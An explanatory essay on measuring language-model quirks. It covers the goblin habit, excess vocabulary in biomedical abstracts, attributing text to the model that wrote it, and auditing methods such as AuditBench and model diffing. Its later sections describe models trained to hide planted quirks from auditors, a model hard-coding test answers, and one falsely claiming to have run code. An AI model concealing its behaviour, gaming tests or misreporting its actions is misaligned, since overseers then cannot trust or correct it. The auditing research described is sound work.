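Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped immediately after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions per response across ChatGPT would have fallen by about two thirds if the responses that had used the personality had begun mentioning goblins at the ordinary rate. The habit remained in other responses because retiring a prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

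Removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data address the causes, but they only help models trained afterwards. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Filtering also depends on knowing which words to look for. Removing every mention of frogs would delete useful biology text, while filtering only goblins and gremlins would miss mentions of raccoons.

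For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI therefore added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found the line after the model's release in late April. According to Cdr.cz's *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů. Interní pravidla OpenAI zní jako pořádná satira*, it appeared twice in the instructions for GPT-5.5 but not in those for older models in the same file. An instruction takes effect without retraining, but only where the prompt includes it. OpenAI also published a command that removes it for users who like the goblins. OpenAI gives no counts of creature mentions with and without the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

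Outside evidence confirms the habit but not its cause. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Arena, whose site had no instruction against mentioning goblins, also found more creature words in GPT-5.5's answers. A small test in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rarely produced goblins. When asked without a system prompt what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one of ten answers, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in none. The post takes this as evidence against a training artefact, but ten answers are too few to detect a rare habit. If a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten would contain none about 90% of the time. Other prompts asked for a creature or a favourite word beginning with G, which doesn't test whether the models use goblins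 as metaphors when discussing something else.

It is unclear whether later models still have the habit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. OpenAI's September note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna contains goals and selected examples, but no figures for how often the habit occurs.

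The review proposes measuring both the share of responses that contain a given expression and the share in which a human reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. If 12 of 1,000 responses mention frogs, and the reader accepts the ten about real frogs but judges the other two unnecessary, the shares are 1.2% and 0.2%. Publishing both shares for each model, on the same prompts, would show whether needless mentions of goblins have stopped and whether the filter has also removed relevant mentions of creatures.

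### Counting excess words

OpenAI first checked "goblin" because an employee had noticed it. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) didn't need someone to notice a word first. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, they compared the use of 26,657 words before and after ChatGPT became available, using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

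For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to get the share $q$ of 2024 abstracts that should contain it. With $p$ as the actual share, the excess is

$$\delta = p - q, \qquad r = \frac{p}{q}$$

The ratio $r$ identifies rare words, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores", which appeared in 13.8 times as many. The gap $\delta$ identifies common words, such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. OpenAI's figure for "goblin" after GPT-5.1 corresponds to a ratio of 2.75, but the gap is unknown.

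Vocabulary also changes for other reasons. In 2021, during the COVID pandemic, 190 words exceeded the thresholds for excess use, but these were mostly words about the subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words exceeded them, and 379 of those were style words, mostly verbs. A new disease would not explain the increase in style words such as "delves".

If the excess comes from language models, the gap for "potential" means that at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with one. Combining words raises this minimum. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points above expectation, and the share with at least one of a separate set of ten common words was 13.4 points above. Kobak and colleagues therefore estimate that at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 were processed with a language model.

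Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened this estimate and applied it to 1.19 million full papers. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with a model's help and $m$ the share of those papers that contain the word. Then

$$p = (1-\beta)\,q + \beta m \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{p-q}{m-q} \ge \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

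The last step holds because $m$ can't exceed 1. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but the new formula gives at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, because the simple gap leaves out papers written with a model's help that would have contained "these" anyway.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 show signs of a model's help, based on the set of words that gave the highest reliable minimum. The figure for full papers is higher partly because one edited passage is enough for a paper to count. For random 255-word passages, they estimate 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

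The new formula is more sensitive to errors in the expected share, especially when that share is high. If 98% of papers contain a marker word and the expected share is 90%, the formula gives an estimate of 80%. If the expected share were actually 95% because people had picked up the words, the estimate would fall to 60%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that a trend from 2018 to 2022 becomes a less reliable guide over time, since people may imitate the style of models or deliberately avoid it. Their estimates broadly agree with surveys, including one in which over 70% of researchers said they used language models to help them write.

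Word counts can show that a habit exists but not what caused it. The cause is less clear for "delve" than for "goblin". Wu and colleagues cite work by Juzek and Ward that identifies training on human preferences as a plausible contributor but does not establish the mechanism.

### Recognising a model by its style

Excess words in abstracts can't show which model a researcher used. To test whether a text can be traced to its model, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 the same prompts. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 per model and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the texts and trained new classifiers to see which features distinguished the models.

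| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Most of the information is in the choice of words, since shuffling them lowered the score by only about six points. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", for instance, while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrased and translated texts that meaning matters too. The paraphrases are weaker evidence for this than the translations, because a paraphrase can keep many of the original words.

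*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the original wording survives when answers are altered. The answers came from models in eight families, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A simple classifier that used only words and short strings of letters was right 80.1% of the time on the original answers and 68.2% after a full paraphrase. With other features added, such as grammar and formatting, accuracy was 81.4% on the originals. It fell to 55.9% when the researchers paraphrased the answers, cut words from both ends and removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation. This test had more candidates and a simpler classifier than the 2025 test, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that models have become more alike.

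A classifier of this kind would detect the goblin habit poorly. If the word appears in one response in a thousand, it can help identify at most 0.1% of responses, so removing the habit would hardly change the classifier's accuracy. The classifier would also miss a word that all the models overuse equally, though a comparison with human writing would reveal it. It also can't show whether a difference is unwanted, since a model may use more headings because its users like them.

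Classifiers are more useful for tracing how style passes from one model to another. Modarres and colleagues compared three small models with the larger ones they had learned from. Classifiers could tell the models in each pair apart with 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6% accuracy (guessing would get 50%), so a model that learns from another doesn't copy its style perfectly.

A model trained on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, may resemble its source more than any other model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), researchers asked five leading models to name the model behind each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The three most accurate models attributed almost every text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The researchers connect this with public reports of distillation.

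The errors fit that explanation but don't prove it. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and a model that has seen little of its writing would have to name a more familiar model instead. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, the closest match among the models it was trained on. A fairer test would include other models as new as Kimi K3 that nobody suspects of learning from Claude. If the same three models attributed those texts to Claude as well, the errors would be better evidence of how those three models guess than of how Kimi was trained.

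## Finding quirks that nobody has named in advance

An experimenter has to suspect that order matters before running a swap test. OpenAI's goblin investigation also started from a suspicion, after users complained about the model's tone. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations have the same limit, since they detect only what their designers set out to measure. In an open search, researchers also have to form the hypothesis, then confirm it on data they didn't use to form it.

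Confirmation matters because an open search tests many guesses. Suppose a researcher tests 100 features of a loan application, such as the applicant's hobbies and the length of the street name, and none of them affects the model's decisions. At the usual 5% significance level, the researcher should expect $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ false discoveries. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

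The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.0005, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery to at most 5%. It also makes real effects harder to detect. If 100 decisions change in a paired test, a split of 61 to 39 is significant at the 5% level, but the corrected level requires 68 to 32. The researcher can instead retest the five discoveries on fresh data, where on average 0.25 of them would pass again. Retesting on the old data would remove none, because it contains the same chance patterns that produced them.

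### Planting a quirk to score the search

When a search of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may have no quirks, or the search may have missed them. To tell the difference, researchers train a known quirk into a model and see whether the search finds it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. An investigator agent is a language model that questions another model and uses research tools to find what is unusual about it. Anthropic's agent had to discover the hidden goal of a specially trained model. It succeeded in only 13% of single investigations, and one weakness was that it tended to settle on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

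Repetition alone could explain that gain. If each investigation has an independent 13% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that at least one of four succeeds and a 75% chance that at least one of ten does. Both of Anthropic's figures may also be too high for new cases, because the company used the same model to develop the agent and to test it.

A researcher described a quirk to a second agent, which wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the quirk from models without it. The two agents' tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than testing it.

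### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 quirks in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some quirks, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

The researchers planted each quirk in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the quirk, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the quirk had appeared. The researchers then trained every model, in a milder or a stronger form, not to admit its quirk when asked. They ended up with 56 models, one for each combination of the fourteen quirks, the two ways of planting them and the two forms of this later training.

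The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can write system prompts, send messages and continue conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to name ten possible quirks, and the run succeeds if a judge model finds that any of the ten matches the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

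Allowing the agent ten guesses is generous, because nine can be wrong without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how often the right idea was among the ten, but not whether the agent could pick it out. With an ordinary model, someone would have to test all ten. If none of them were real, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false discovery about 40% of the time.

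Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue a text outside a conversation. In the automated versions, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. The table shows success rates across all 56 models.

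| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three sampling techniques made no difference when the agent used them by hand, so the improvement came from automating them. Most of the improvement was in models trained on documents. With automated text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those models after the milder secrecy training and 82.6% after the stronger. Text completion may have worked so well because it resembles the way these models learned about their quirks. For models trained on conversations and then given the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat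 by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, can reveal clues to a planted quirk. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic through ordinary chat. In user sampling, however, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the automated version, the agent found the quirk in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The clue came from the training data, which contained many such users, so a quirk that arose in some other way might not leave one.

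Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent tools that read the model's activations. A linear probe would help little here, because someone has to choose the property it detects. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features without anyone choosing them in advance, and the agent sees a short description of each. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 runs with automated prefilling and in 15 with automated text completion, neither of which reads the activations.

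In document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

### Good evidence that an agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools without an agent by giving their output to a judge model that had been told the planted quirk and asking it whether the output pointed to that quirk. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, partly because recognising evidence for a known quirk is easier than guessing the quirk from the evidence.

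Agents also ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where manual text completion was available, the agent never used it. Agents with the manual version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the quirks that the automated version reliably revealed.

Other tools distracted the agents. Petri tests a model in preset scenarios, many of them about sabotage, and summarises the results. Its reports helped the agents recognise models that agree with users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs. But for models that care unusually strongly about animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the reports questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to check suggestions in the reports. Steering models towards honesty caused a similar problem, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

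Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection, so the results partly reflect the choice of agent.

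### Model diffing

Model diffing is a way to look for quirks by comparing two models, usually one model before and after tuning. OpenAI did something similar when it compared how often successive versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but staff had to choose the word first. Other methods start from the models' weights or output probabilities and don't need a list of words.

One of them uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table of numbers into simple parts ordered by size. For one table of weights in the network, the change made by tuning is

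$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each part responds to one direction $v_k$ in the activations and adds to one direction $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. SVD rank truncation adds only the first part to the base model and discards the rest. A small example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

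The two parts have strengths of 4 and 2, so the method keeps the stronger one, the table of 2s. The hope is that the largest part contains the quirk and the smaller ones contain the secrecy training. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post that tests the method on AuditBench, says there is no strong theoretical reason to expect such a neat separation.

Each truncated model answered 15 questions about unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. It succeeded on 85 to 98% of the models trained on documents but only 18 to 38% of those trained on conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports the same pattern, with large improvements on document-trained models and almost none on the others.

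These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose agent used a different model and had no access to the base model. Giving GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 questions would show how much of the success came from truncation.

AuditBench also suits the method because each of its models has exactly one planted quirk. The post also tested the method on another model, which had learned 52 habits, such as writing numbers with an unnecessary decimal place. With only the largest part of each change, GPT-5 identified none of the habits. With the two or three largest parts, it identified three out of a possible ten.

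The ICML paper's second method, adversarial decoding, compares the models' next-token scores and exaggerates the difference. In a simple version, the new score for token $i$ is

$$z_i' = z_i^{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(z_i^{\text{tuned}} - z_i^{\text{ref}})$$

where "ref" is the reference model and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose only two words are possible, and one of them has a probability of 2% in the tuned model and 0.1% in the reference. With $\alpha = 2$, its probability rises to 89%. A word that the tuned model would almost never write therefore becomes easy to see. The paper reports that this method does as well as truncation. It also works without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

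Comparing a tuned model with its base model can reveal only what differs between them. Many of Ansari's base models already favoured 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, and subtracting the base model would hide that part of the preference. It would also hide any position bias that comes from the architecture, which tuning leaves unchanged.

Simpler comparisons can also work well. Kempf and colleagues found that asking a language model to describe how two models differ was about as effective as a method based on sparse autoencoders, though the language model's descriptions were usually more general. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, when the change was subtle, agents that compared two models did better than agents that examined only one. On a model with a planted secret, the agents found real differences but not the intended one. The post attributes this to the model rather than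 the agents. If that is right, even a planted quirk doesn't always give a reliable answer to test against, because training can change a model in unplanned ways.

### Do planted quirks resemble natural ones?

Planted quirks are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers train them in with thousands of examples of one behaviour and check that the model shows it clearly. Such narrow training may also change only a small part of the model's internal representations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A natural quirk may have many weak causes spread throughout training.

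Sample size also matters. Suppose that adding an irrelevant detail to a résumé changes 8% of a model's decisions from no to yes and 4% from yes to no, a net effect of four percentage points. An agent that tested 50 pairs of résumés, with and without the detail, would find about four changes in one direction and two in the other, which looks like noise. With 1,336 pairs, the expected split is 107 to 53, which would be significant even at the corrected threshold of 0.0005.

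On the other hand, plain questions might reveal more about an ordinary model than about one from AuditBench, which was trained to keep its quirks secret. Nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its habit of mentioning goblins, for example. But a model may also have a habit that it can't describe, and then asking wouldn't help.

In AuditBench, the success rate averaged over all the tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder secrecy training and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger kind, though both groups had the same 14 planted quirks. If the training method alone can make that much difference, a success rate on planted quirks can't be used to predict the rate on natural ones.

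### Natural quirks found by automated search

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched six ordinary open models and catalogued over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. One method used access to the model's internals to gradually change prompts so that a behaviour became more likely, and another generated and tested large numbers of prompts. The researchers chose broad categories in advance, such as misinformation and false claims about the model's own actions, so the search was only partly open-ended. Some findings were still hard to foresee, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

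A judge model decided whether each response showed the behaviour, and the search exploited mistakes in the judge's instructions. An early version of those instructions counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm. People therefore reviewed the results and corrected the instructions over several rounds.

The researchers also sampled many new responses to the prompts they had found, because a large search finds some rare events by luck. If every prompt produced a behaviour 1% of the time, trying 10,000 prompts once each would give about 100 hits, even though none of those prompts would be special. In the new samples, some behaviours appeared in about 1% of responses and others almost every time. Resampling shows how often a prompt produces a behaviour, but not which part of the prompt is responsible. Finding the responsible part of the lifeboat question would require changing one feature at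 a time, such as the wording or the formatting.

One finding has had a further check. The search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't. It found none that made the model lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained the model on examples of each behaviour while allowing only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters to change. They reasoned that a model should need fewer parameters to learn something it already tends to do. Their measure is

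$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Before this training, the researchers' own test prompts had shown no sign of the false claims.

The result agrees with the search but is weaker evidence than a controlled test of the prompt. Qwen's safety training may make it resist expressing anger and giving drug advice more than making a false claim about code, which could also explain the difference. The researchers used more neutral comparisons for Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations. Gemma learned to express distress with 5% of the parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with birds. The researchers haven't established how often the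 method gives a wrong result. It also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can be used to check a hypothesis but not to generate one.

### A search with a controlled test built in

The best example so far is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which searched for features that affect a model's decisions but that the model rarely mentions in its reasoning. Seven models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students.

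For each task, a language model read 30 applications and proposed features that might matter. It didn't see any of the decisions, so chance patterns in them couldn't influence its proposals. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and used McNemar's test to compare the decisions. The tests used 766 to 2,500 applications per feature and a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. They ran in stages, and stopping early required stronger evidence because repeated checks make false positives more likely. Finally, the researchers discarded any feature that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

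The search rediscovered preferences for women and for minority applicants that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found preferences that those studies hadn't covered. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, invited applicants 4.0 percentage points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, though the software job didn't ask for it. Three models approved loans 2.1 to 4.8 points more often for applicants who seemed proficient in English. Two of these also favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

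Seven models and three tasks make 21 searches, each with up to a 5% chance of producing a false discovery. About one search could therefore have produced false discoveries, which can't account for most of the results. But a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a stricter threshold. This is possibly because the intervals were calculated without accounting for the pairing of the applications, which would make them too wide.

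Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on preferences they planted through the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B. It detected 34 of 40 secret preferences and correctly discarded all 40 that the model stated openly. In five repeated searches of a smaller Gemma model, it found the gender preference every time and the preference for proficient English four times.

The paired versions give much stronger evidence of these effects than a correlation in ordinary applications would, but a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended feature. A judge model removed 42% of the proposed features for this reason, and some faulty pairs may have remained. A real effect also isn't necessarily a quirk, since an employer might value a second language. A follow-up test suggested that the Spanish effect had an ethnic or cultural component beyond a general preference for people who speak several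 languages.

The search can confirm only hypotheses that the first language model proposes. That model looks for features of a single application, so it would be unlikely to propose that the order of two applicants matters.
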